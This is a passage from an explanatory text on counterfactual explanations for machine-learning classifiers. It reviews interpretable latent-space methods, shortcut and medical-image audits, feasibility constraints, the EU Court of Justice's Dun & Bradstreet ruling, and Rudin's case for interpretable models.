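The tutorial should use animals with different biases, as the original did. Participants then study their explanations and put them away before the test begins. The first part consists of new images, half of which the classifier gets wrong. Participants say which animal they see and then which one the classifier will choose, so that the researchers can separate the two judgements. Some animals should have legs near the middle position. Colour is the best remaining clue for these animals, so only people who have noticed its role should do much better than chance.

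In the second part, participants see an image of an animal and the classifier's decision, and predict whether the decision would change if only the background, the colour or another single attribute were different. The researchers can get the correct answer by running the classifier on both images, which avoids the dispute over whether posture is "relevant". The decision should change in half of the pairs, so that always answering "no" is no better than guessing. Participants rate clarity and trust last, so that these ratings cannot influence their other answers. The researchers can then check whether the ratings predict who did well.

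The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% correct on a single yes-or-no question, a study needs about 82 people per group. For a rise from 80% to 90%, it needs about 200. If a fifth of participants are excluded, as in the original study, four groups of 82 require recruiting about 410 people. Sixt and colleagues estimated the cost of comparing one method with the grid at about £1,400, or just under £9 per person. At that rate, a study with 410 people would cost around £3,600. Testing several differences at once requires more people.

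Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their planned main comparison and their rules for excluding people. The safest rule is to exclude only people who fail a test taken before they see any explanation, because failing to understand the explanation is one of the outcomes being studied. If the researchers must exclude people later, they should also report the results for everyone who finished.

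A second round could use photographs if the researchers know something surprising about the classifier. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) finds such facts by adjusting the inputs of an image generator until two classifiers disagree as strongly as possible about the result. It showed that a classifier based on CLIP labels a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and confirmed the error with real photographs. Participants could study counterfactuals for other images of spoons and then predict the label for a metal spoon on a wooden table. Few people would guess the classifier's answer from common sense, so a correct prediction would be good evidence that they had learned something from the explanations.

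## Making the latent change itself readable

The participants in these studies saw finished examples, not the latent steps that produced them. The steps would have looked like lists of unnamed numbers, and Delaunay and colleagues object to this. But if one latent direction made a face smile and changed nothing else, a method could report its step as "more smile", which is as clear as an instruction to replace one word. People could also choose such a step themselves, as they can with Polyjuice's control codes.

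### Building the space from named features

In *Interpretable Latent Space to Enable Counterfactual Explanations*, Bodria, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) compute each latent coordinate as a weighted sum of the input's features. Each feature therefore has a fixed direction *w*<sub>i</sub> in the latent space, so one more unit of income, for example, moves every applicant's latent point in the same way. They choose the weights so that similar inputs stay close together, and train the classifier on the latent points.

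To find a counterfactual, they group the latent points that the classifier puts in the other class into clusters, and aim for the centre *c* of the nearest cluster. For each feature, they calculate the value that would bring the latent point *z* as close as possible to *c* if nothing else changed. Their formula simplifies to

$$x'_i = x_i + \frac{w_i^\top (c - z)}{w_i^\top w_i}$$

They apply whichever single change gets closest to *c*, run the classifier, and repeat until the decision flips.

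Suppose one extra unit of income moves the point *z* by (2, 1), one extra open loan moves it by (−1, 1), and the vector from *z* to the centre, *c* − *z*, is (3, 0). The best change in income is 6/5 = 1.2 units, which leaves a distance of 1.3 to the centre. The best change in open loans is −3/2, which leaves a distance of 2.1, so the method raises income first. If the prediction is still a refusal, the next step lowers the number of open loans by 0.9.

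On five tabular datasets, this method changed fewer features than the two methods Bodria and colleagues compared it with. On a credit dataset with 59 features, it changed 11% of them on average, versus 39% for a method that samples points at growing distances and 99% for gradient descent. However, its counterfactuals were further from the originals on all five datasets. For one person in a census dataset, it changed only marital status, which is easy to read but would make poor advice.

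Bodria and colleagues argue that people understand these counterfactuals more easily because they often change one feature at a time when they reason, but the study did not test this with participants. The readable space may also make the classifier less accurate. Among five compressed spaces, it gave the best accuracy on 7 of 12 datasets, but the comparison did not include classifiers trained on the original features.

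The method cannot explain an existing model, because the classifier has to learn in the readable space from the start. The space is also only as readable as the features that go into it. On handwritten digits, where the features are pixels, Bodria and colleagues found that the counterfactuals resembled adversarial attacks.

### Finding directions that change one visible attribute

For photographs, readable attributes such as glasses or an open mouth have to be found among combinations of pixels. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) look for them in StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network in which a single latent coordinate often controls a single visible attribute.

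An ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so it may leave out details that affect the classifier's output. StylEx, a modified version of StyleGAN2, therefore receives the classifier's output for each training image. It also learns to reconstruct images so that the classifier gives the same output for the reconstruction as for the original.

A search called AttFind then changes each coordinate in both directions on a set of images and records the effect on the classifier's score. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, removes the images on which changing that coordinate alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. The next coordinate is therefore more likely to explain different images.

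Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two other animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98% of the time for four classifiers, when guessing would give 50%. With coordinates that an earlier method had selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2, they were right 65 to 91% of the time.

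A different group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top coordinate of a classifier that judges whether a face looks young or old, everyone used the word "glasses". Everyone's descriptions shared a word for all but one of the coordinates tested, compared with fewer than half for the earlier method.

This is good evidence that people would independently give these directions similar names. But asking about the most prominent change doesn't reveal the less prominent ones. If a coordinate that adds glasses also added a few wrinkles, participants would still write "glasses", even if the classifier responded mainly to the wrinkles.

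Lang and colleagues also measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the decision. For retinal scans, it always did when the classifier was involved in training the generator. It never did without the classifier, because the generator then produced only healthy-looking eyes. For perceived age, involving the classifier made almost no difference (93.9% versus 93.0%). For cats and dogs, changing ten attributes flipped only 25% of decisions. Flipping 94% took forty changes, and an explanation with that many is hard to read even if every change has a name.

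A direction can also work on many images even if no one has named what it changes. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) make small random changes to the latent code of a single image, decode the results, and record the classifier's output and the visual distance from the original. They then train a small network to predict both numbers from the code, and use its gradient as the direction. They report that a direction found from one image can flip the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. Because the method needs only the classifier's outputs, an outside auditor could use it. But someone still has to look at the images to work out what the direction changes, which may be several attributes at once.

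### Solving for the step along each component

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced DiDAE, and Bender and colleagues ran more tests of it later that year. DiDAE uses an existing vision model, such as CLIP, to turn an image into a vector *z*. It then divides *z* into components, each with its own direction *v*<sub>k</sub>.

Bender and Morik choose the components in one of two ways. If the images have labels for attributes such as "male" or "blond hair", they rotate the axes of the latent space to match the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise, they use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

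To explain a classifier, they first fit a linear imitation of it, which gives each vector the score *w*ᵀ*z*. The step along component *k* is then

$$\delta_k = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k, \qquad w^\top(z + \delta_k) = -w^\top z$$

The score keeps its size but changes its sign. Mirror-CFE also reverses the score, but it moves along *w*, which may mix all the components. DiDAE produces a separate counterfactual for each component, and a diffusion model decodes each one into an image.

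Suppose the components for the artificial animals were exactly the legs, colour and background. The original score was 1.8, and the classifier gave the legs a weight of 2 and the colour a weight of 1. Reversing the score to −1.8 by changing only the legs takes a step of −2 × 1.8/2 = −1.8, which moves the legs from 1 to −0.8. Changing only the colour takes a step of −3.6, from 1 to −2.6. The background has a weight of 0, so the formula would divide by zero, and no change in the background can flip the decision.

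But if colours run from 0 to 1, no image has a colour of −2.6. The less weight a component has, the larger the step becomes. The decoder still outputs an image when the resulting vector is impossible. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits leave the region their decoder can handle.

The formula let DiDAE generate about 12 counterfactual faces per second, while DiME and SCE generated one or two every 100 seconds. However, the step is exact only for the linear imitation. For a classifier of blond hair, 42% of DiDAE's attempts flipped both the real classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 92% for SCE. Bender and Morik describe SCE as slightly better, which fits the gains from retraining (23.4% for SCE versus 20.4% for DiDAE) but understates the difference in flips.

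Bender and Morik checked what the components meant by looking at pictures. In the images of a square against a plain background, the first component from singular value decomposition was the brightness of the square and the fourth was the brightness of the background. The second and third each mixed horizontal and vertical position. As they point out, two diagonal axes describe a position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one. Nothing in the mathematics favors the axes people have words for. This was an easy test, because the vision model had learned to predict exactly these four properties.

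### Sparse autoencoders and tissue slides

Singular value decomposition finds no more components than the vector has numbers, but images can differ in many more ways than that. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a dense vector *h* as a much longer list of features *a*, most of which are zero for any one input:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, a + b_d$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes this sum as small as possible, on average:

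$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the vector, and the second penalises active features. If only features 3 and 70 are active, with values of 2 and 1, the reconstruction is twice column 3 of *W*<sub>d</sub>, plus column 70, plus the constant *b*<sub>d</sub>. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

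In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) use such features to explain classifiers of cancer slides. They cut each slide into small square tiles, and an existing pathology model turns each tile into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The classifier bases its decision on a weighted average of these vectors. The sparse autoencoder, trained on 141 million tiles, rewrites each vector in terms of 12,288 features. Qin and colleagues describe one feature as striated muscle and another as small bubbles inside cells, based on the tiles that activate each feature most.

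To turn healthy tissue into tumour tissue, they select the feature whose activity differs most between tumour slides and healthy ones, giving more weight to tiles that matter more to the classifier. They then average the complete sparse codes of the ten tiles that activate this feature most. This average, *p*, is the target for the edit:

$$a' = (1 - s)\,a + s\,p, \qquad h' = (1 - \beta)\,h + \beta\,(W_d\, a' + b_d)$$

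In most experiments *s* was 0.9 and β was 0.1, so the sparse code moved most of the way to the target, but nine tenths of the final vector still came from the original tile. A diffusion model turns *h′* into a new tile, and the classifier then reclassifies the slide.

For comparison, Qin and colleagues tested edits that changed only the selected feature, which often caused unrelated changes or visible damage. Using the average of ten tiles gave better images but made the step harder to interpret. The step now means "more like these ten tiles" instead of "more gland formation", and the tiles may share other properties unrelated to the feature's name.

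They tested nine kinds of change on 134 slides. In colon tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles raised the predicted probability of a tumour to nearly 1. It was much harder to make head and neck tumours look as if a papillomavirus had caused them. The predicted probability of the virus passed 0.5 only after half of the tiles had been edited, and reached only about 0.7 when all of them had. The classifier may respond to signs of the virus that the ten tiles lack.

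Six pathologists then reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists per case, without knowing how each image had been made. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those from two simpler versions, one of which changed only a single feature. In 58 of 60, they judged that the edited image fitted the target class better than the original did. This supports the claim that the edits are medically recognisable, but the pathologists did not name the features or check the researchers' names for them.

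In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tested sparse features by changing the classifier instead of the image. One feature of an image classifier responded to churches and to petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, so Flovik called it the "tower" feature. Weakening its influence made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps, barely affected churches, and made it slightly better at recognising chain saws. The name fits the images that activate the feature, but a reader couldn't infer from it that the classifier also uses the feature as evidence against a chain saw, or that the classifier can recognise churches without the feature.

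### Fixing the names before training

One can train the generator on attributes that already have names instead of naming features afterwards. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) does this with face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "young". Its method, C-VCE, uses a concept bottleneck instead of a sparse autoencoder. The bottleneck is a layer in the middle of the diffusion model that has to predict the labels. The later layers use these predictions when they estimate the noise to remove.

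To add a smile, the user sets that label to 1. The model estimates the noise once with the new labels *c′* and once with its own predictions, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{own} + (1 + w)\,(\epsilon_{c'} - \epsilon_{own})$$

The main comparison uses *w* = 3, which multiplies the difference by four. The gradient of a separate classifier determines which parts of the image may change. What appears in those parts depends mainly on what the generator has learned about smiles.

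In a test of adding smiles, 97.9% of C-VCE's images flipped the decision, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, a method guided by a classifier's gradient. C-VCE's images stayed closer to the originals, with an average pixel change of 0.0156, compared with 0.0227 for L-DVCE.

When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, however, C-VCE flipped only 1.3% of the decisions, while L-DVCE flipped 74.8%. They explain that bearded women are rare in the training data, and present C-VCE's behaviour as a strength because L-DVCE's pictures contained obvious flaws. This is reasonable if the goal is a realistic picture, but it leaves a serious gap in the explanation, because the classifier may respond to a beard on any face and C-VCE would hardly ever show it.

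Changing a label also changes more than its name suggests. When Oueslati and colleagues switched a face to "male", C-VCE left the hair long but removed makeup, because makeup is more closely linked to sex than hair length is in the training data. A reader who saw only the label "male" would not know that the makeup had changed too, and the flip in the classifier's prediction might depend on it.

### Turning an edited vector back into text

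Language models also represent texts as vectors, but most have no decoder that turns a vector back into the text. An inversion model learns from pairs of texts and vectors to write a text that matches a given vector. It can also encode its draft, compare the result with the target vector, and revise the draft to bring its vector closer to the target.

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, used an inversion model to change the gender in short biographies. The method first learns two reversible functions, *f*<sub>w</sub> for biographies of women and *f*<sub>m</sub> for biographies of men. Each turns the vectors of its group into approximately the same bell-shaped distribution. To make a woman's biography into a man's, it applies the first function and then reverses the second:

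$$x' = f_m^{-1}(f_w(x))$$

In the simplest case, this matches percentiles, so a coordinate at the 70th percentile of the women's biographies moves to the 70th percentile of the men's. The experiment did this in four rounds, rotating the axes before each one so that combinations of coordinates would match too. Most of the resulting change is a shift from the middle of one group towards the middle of the other, so "gender" is a fair name for it.

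Saillenfest compared the decoded texts with versions of the biographies in which a simple rule had swapped only the gender words. BLEU measures how many words and phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Vector given to the inversion model | Gender words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the correctly swapped text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Original plus the difference between group averages | 46% | 61.0 |
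| Linear matching of the two groups | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |

MUtE changed gender words more reliably than the two simpler edits, but it preserved much less of the text. Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits score well on overlap mainly because they change too little. That may explain part of the gap, but the first row suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Given the vector of a correctly swapped text, the inversion model got almost all the gender words right and still scored 78.7 on overlap, so changing the gender doesn't require losing so much of the wording. The inversion model was the same in every row, so most of MUtE's loss must come from the edited vector.

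In one of the printed examples, MUtE changes more than the person's gender. The original describes a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. In MUtE's version, he becomes a woman, but the college also moves to South Carolina and the doctorate comes from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

Saillenfest did not use these texts to explain a classifier. If a classifier of job applications changed its decision about this biography, we would still have to undo each change separately to find out whether the gender or the university caused the new decision.

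### What the names leave unchecked

A readable direction can mislead people in three ways. It may change something besides the attribute in its name, the name may be wrong, or the classifier may use features that have no direction of their own. The methods check these problems to very different degrees:

| Method | Source of the names | Other changes | Accuracy of the names | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
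| Bodria and colleagues' latent space | Table columns | All visible in the table | No check needed | Impossible, since the classifier uses only this space |
| StylEx | Participants | Not measured | Two tests with participants | Share of decisions flipped by ten attributes |
| DiDAE | Labels, or researchers looking at pictures | Inspected in pictures | Inspected in pictures | Partly, through flips of the real classifier |
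| SCALE | Researchers looking at tiles | Seen when editing single features | Pathologists judged the target class, not the names | Not tested directly |
| C-VCE | Labels in the dataset | Distance from the original | Flips of a separate classifier | One gap found, with beards |
| MUtE | Gender labels | Overlap with the swapped text | Count of gender words | No classifier to explain |

Of the methods for images, only StylEx has evidence that people agree on names for the latent changes. Its test would be stricter if a second group of participants had to pick the matching animation using only the first group's names. Participants should also list every change they notice, because the less prominent changes may be the ones that affect the classifier.

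One can look for missing features by rebuilding the input from the named features alone and running the classifier on the result. If the score changes a lot, the classifier uses something the named features don't cover. StylEx trains its generator to keep the classifier's output the same after reconstruction, but the reconstruction uses all the latent coordinates, most of which have no names. In SCALE, nine tenths of the edited vector comes from the original tile, so the images can look right even if the sparse features leave out something important.

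A high flip rate cannot replace this check. In the artificial animals example, changing the legs is enough to flip any decision, so a latent space whose only named direction was "legs" would have a perfect flip rate. Its users would not discover that the classifier also relies on colour.

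## Deciding what transparency can be claimed

Whether a method makes a classifier transparent depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. For example, a latent space whose only named direction is "legs" is good enough for someone who wants to know whether the legs can change a decision, but not for an auditor looking for a colour bias.

### Finding a shortcut

Auditors often look for shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted shortcuts in datasets and compared ways of correcting the classifiers that learned them. In one dataset, they added a watermark to photographs of faces and made it bolder in most pictures of smiling people. They then generated "smiling"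 counterfactuals for people who were not smiling. In one of these, the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes bolder. This picture is easy to interpret, even though the diffusion model used to generate it is not.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed this fault. In one version of the data, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the non-smiling faces had a faint one. A classifier that looked only at the watermark would be right on 98% of the validation images, because they had the same pattern. It would be right on only half of the test images, which included every combination of smile and watermark equally often.

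Delzer and Bender tried five methods of correcting the classifiers. One of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works like the retraining behind the gain measure described earlier. A teacher picks out the counterfactuals in which the person still isn't smiling, and these go into the training set with the label "not smiling". The training set of 800 images had only eight unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, and the failed counterfactuals supply more of them. The method leaves out counterfactuals with a real smile because they would mostly add to groups that are already large.

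This method improved the classifiers most consistently across five datasets. In one dataset, of ovarian follicle images, the shortcut arose naturally because growing follicles are usually larger, although the correct criterion is the number of cell layers. The other four methods need labels marking which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic tool for producing such labels worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Bender helped develop both the winning method and the explainer it relies on, so an independent comparison would be useful.

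The watermark was also an easy case. Heat maps of the same classifier, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a decision, clearly marked the corner containing it. Counterfactuals have a bigger advantage when features overlap. Another dataset combined pink-tinted tissue slides from one hospital with purple-tinted slides from another. A heat map can hardly mark a tint that covers the whole slide, but a counterfactual can visibly change it.

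One confirmed counterfactual can be enough to show that a classifier uses a shortcut, but a set of sensible-looking counterfactuals can't show that it uses none. If a shortcut affects 2% of images, a random sample of 100 will contain no affected image about 13% of the time. The generator may also be unable to draw the shortcut. An engineer who only wants to know whether some meaningless change can flip a decision may do better with a search that uses no generator, such as the one Kelly and colleagues built for medical images.

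### What experts have to add

Anyone can see that a watermark has nothing to do with smiling, but most people couldn't name the difference between two nearly identical pictures of a mole, let alone say whether it should matter.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Two came from phone apps. The study later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

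For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a photograph into two new versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. They compared these two versions with each other instead of with the photograph. If the generators blur every image a little, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't look like a reason for the decision.

The new form of the method also removes a source of irrelevant changes. In the earlier form, a second network checked whether a "malignant" picture looked like real images that the classifier scores similarly. This rewarded the generator for copying anything typical of those images, whether or not the classifier responded to it. The second network now checks only whether the picture looks like a real skin image of any kind.

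Two dermatologists then did most of the interpretation. They rejected pictures with visible defects. For each remaining pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma, without knowing which version was which, and described every difference they noticed. At first they used their own words, which the researchers grouped into a list of terms such as "prominence of skin grooves". Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so at that rate the 192 images selected for each of the five classifiers would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

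For every classifier, the most frequent difference was how dark the spot was, which dermatologists also consider. The classifiers also responded to the pinkness of the surrounding skin. To test this without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, which matched the counterfactuals. This is strong evidence that the tint affects the classifiers, but the researchers had no reliable way to alter most of the other features separately, so the evidence for those still depends on the generator.

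Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, says that heat maps aren't suited to features that overlap and show up as textures and tones (*More than skin deep*, a 2024 university news article from the Allen School).

The dermatologists on the team also had to judge which of the classifiers' behaviours were faults. One classifier classified a harmless spot as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pattern. The dermatologists considered this error reasonable because they would have taken a tissue sample for the same reason. They found no similar justification for classifiers that treated hair on the surrounding skin as a sign that a spot was harmless.

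The malignant versions often had darker skin around the spot, but even they could not tell from the pictures alone whether this reflected skin tone, lighting or camera settings, which the generator may combine. DeGrave and colleagues also acknowledge that people may overlook patterns for which they have no concept, so the list of named differences may be incomplete.

Other findings make sense only to someone who knows how the images were collected. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used StylEx to study eight prediction tasks on eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They showed the most influential visual attributes to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. Eyeliner was one of these attributes for a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye.

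Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, suggest this is likely because women wear make-up more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. An eye specialist could recognise the eyeliner, but explaining its link to haemoglobin depends on knowing who is in the photographs.

A chest X-ray classifier that predicted patients' race was harder to explain. One attribute made the collarbones appear lower, but their apparent position also depends on whether the patient stands for the X-ray or lies in a hospital bed. The researchers checked the dataset and found that the proportion of each race differed between the two kinds of X-ray, in the direction that would produce this effect. The classifier may therefore have learned something about how patients receive care, although this check doesn't rule out other causes.

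The panel sorted its interpretations into four groups, from known medical associations to probable bias in the data. Lang and colleagues treat all of them as hypotheses and say the method isn't designed to establish causes. It can show that adding eyeliner to an image changes the classifier's output, provided the edit changes nothing else. But it can't explain why eyeliner and haemoglobin are associated in the data, which would require studying people rather than generated images.

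### Examples that ask for the impossible

An applicant refused a loan may want advice, but a decoder is a poor source of it because it regenerates every column of the applicant's record to resemble its training data. If people with approved loans are often younger or married, the decoded record may well describe someone younger or married too.

Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, measured how often this happens. On US census data, a classifier predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and ten methods produced counterfactuals. The researchers counted how many of these obeyed the rule that a person's age can't fall:

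| Method | How it finds the example | Decisions flipped | Examples that obey the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Net | Autoencoder that receives the wanted class | 100% | 34.85% |
| REVISE | Search in a latent space | 100% | 37.12% |
| CEILS | Latent space that models causes | 24.40% | 59.01% |
| DiCE | Random changes to table features | 93.24% | 8.02% |
| FCx-U | Autoencoder trained to obey the rule | 100% | 91.04% |

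VC-Net's counterfactual examples flipped every decision, but about two thirds of them required people to become younger. DiCE, which changes the columns directly, did even worse, so latent spaces are not the only source of this error. Any method without a rule against lowering age can make it.

FCx-U, one of the two versions that Markou and colleagues built, is trained with a penalty for lowering a person's age. The penalty only makes violations less common, although they write that their approach guarantees feasibility. On a second census dataset, a quarter of FCx-U's examples still broke the rule. The score also covers only this rule, so an example that passes may require some other impossible change. On the data in the table, FCx-U changed an average of 4.5 of the nine features, which is a lot for a person to change.

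A simple repair is to undo the age change and run the classifier again. If the decision flips back, the person needs a different example.

No one can carry out a latent step such as "add 0.3 to coordinate 12", even when every value in the decoded record is possible. The person has to act on income, debts and bills, which affect one another in ways the decoder may not have learned. In one of Latent-CF's loan examples, the applicant's credit score rises by 67 points. She can't set her score directly. She could pay her bills on time for a year, but meanwhile her income may change and the bank may retrain its classifier.

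### What EU law asks for

Counterfactuals can also help a person challenge a decision, even when the changes they show are impossible. An example that flips the decision only by making her ten years younger is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that her age counted against her. Markou and colleagues copy features such as race unchanged into every counterfactual. This makes sense for advice, but an applicant who suspects discrimination would never see the comparison that could support her case. A company that shows only achievable changes therefore can't claim to have shown what the decision depended on.

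In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the information owed to such a person (case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her credit. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and a second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company must do.

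According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. The Court adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Nor is describing every step, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

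If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude the right of access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The Court thus names something very close to a counterfactual explanation as one suitable way to inform people. The word "could" matters, because the ruling neither requires a counterfactual in every case nor says that one is always sufficient. The press release doesn't mention generators or latent spaces. The following table is one way to apply its wording to them:

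| What the company gives the customer | Could it show how different data would have changed the result? |
|---|---|
| Her own record with one or a few named values changed, confirmed by the real classifier | Yes |
| A tested range, such as "any income from £45,000 to £60,000, with everything else the same" | Yes, and it describes the extent of the change better than a single value |
| A decoded record in which many values differ | Only after the company has removed the changes that had no effect |
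| A comparison between a counterfactual and the decoded version of her record | No, because the decoded version may contain data that aren't hers |
| A counterfactual tested only on a simplified imitation of the classifier | No, because the imitation didn't make the decision |
| The latent step, or the program that computed it | No, because she can't understand it |

A latent search can therefore help find a suitable example, as long as the company translates the result back into the customer's own data and tests it there. The first two rows can be hard to fill for images. A face recognition system may reject someone's photograph and accept a generated face, but the generated face comes with no description of what had to change or by how much.

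### Why examples don't add up to a rule

Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts five for each open loan, and approves anyone who reaches 30. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has three open loans gets 15 points. Four different changes would bring her to exactly 30:

- earn £45,000 and keep all three loans
- earn £40,000 and pay off one loan
- earn £35,000 and pay off two loans
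- keep the same income and pay off all three loans

All four are valid, and none contains an unnecessary change. The distance measure determines which one she receives. With the earlier figures, where £8,000 counts as much as one loan, the closest is the £15,000 raise. If £4,000 counts as much as one loan, the closest is paying off all three loans. The bank's rule is the same in both cases, but she would conclude from the first explanation that income matters and from the second that loans do.

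Suppose a second bank approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 or has no open loans. Like the first bank, it refuses this applicant but would accept her if she earned £45,000 or had no loans. Someone who had seen only these two counterfactuals could not tell the banks apart. Yet an applicant who earns £25,000 and has no loans would get a loan only from the second bank.

More examples would help if they fell where the two rules differ. The second example in the list falls there, because the second bank would refuse someone with £40,000 and two loans. But a method that returns only the closest counterfactual may never produce such an example. The explainer that Delzer and Bender used partly addresses this by blocking directions it has already taken, so the next counterfactual has to change something else. Using a latent space also limits the examples, because the decoder mostly returns typical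 inputs, and the classifier may behave quite differently on unusual ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to realistic skin images and warn that they learned little about features that rarely appear in them.

Counting features over many counterfactuals gives a better overview, but the counts are easy to misread because they can show that a feature matters in many cases without showing how much. In the skin study, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the classifier modelled on a competition winner, in up to 42% of pairs. But when the researchers shifted the colours directly, the output of a different classifier, DeepDerm, changed most, falling by up to 0.17. A count depends on how often the feature occurs, how readily the generator changes it and how easily people notice it.

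The user experiments point the same way, since counterfactuals seldom made people better at predicting what a classifier would do with new inputs.

### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it, because the explanation would then be the same as the model and no one would need the black box. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the reader doesn't know which 10% are wrong.

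She also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. In her best-known example, a few short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts that may draw on more than 130 factors. She expects the difference in accuracy to be usually small when the columns of a table have clear meanings.

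Her first argument applies less directly to a single counterfactual than to a summary of the whole model. A confirmed flip is exactly right about one changed input, but any general conclusion drawn from it is an approximation, as the example with the two banks shows. If the first bank published its rule, the applicant could work out all four of her options, and anyone else's. For loans and other decisions based on tabular data, a company that prefers a black box and a generator should at least show that a readable model performed worse.

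The usual reply is that there is often no such choice with images and language. A rule about 150,000 pixel values would be no easier to understand than a neural network, even if it were short. Dermatologists have names for the features they use, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, but a person or a model must first detect those features in the photograph, and today another neural network usually does this.

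Rudin accepts that images are harder, but not that they require a black box. She helped to develop a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. A person can see that it matched one wing to another, but may not know whether it compared colour, shape or something else, because it measures similarity in a latent space. Its decisions are therefore more transparent than a standard network's, but only partly so.

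The reply is therefore convincing for many classifiers of photographs and long texts, but it doesn't justify using a black box for every image or sentence. In the comparison by Delaunay and colleagues, even the classifiers that used only word counts labelled every text message correctly. Those classifiers weren't readable either, but for a task that easy it would make sense to first try a classifier based on a short list of words.

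### Matching the claim to the evidence

Where a black box is the only workable option, its owner can still make limited claims about it. Each of the claims below needs evidence of its own:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Weaker evidence that people often offer |
|---|---|---|
| "The decision flips" | The real classifier gives the finished example a new label, and gives the original label to both the input and its decoded version | A flip predicted in the latent space, or a flip in an imitation of the classifier |
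| "This feature matters" | Changing only this feature moves the classifier's score; for a general claim, the same test on many varied inputs | A visible difference between two pictures, or an expert's name for it |
| "People understand the model" | People predict its decisions on new inputs better than others who saw the same number of examples without explanations, including cases where the model is wrong | High ratings for clarity, satisfaction or trust |
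| "The person can act on it" | The person can make every change, the estimate includes the side effects of making them, and the classifier in use at the next application accepts the result | A high flip rate, or a close resemblance to real data |
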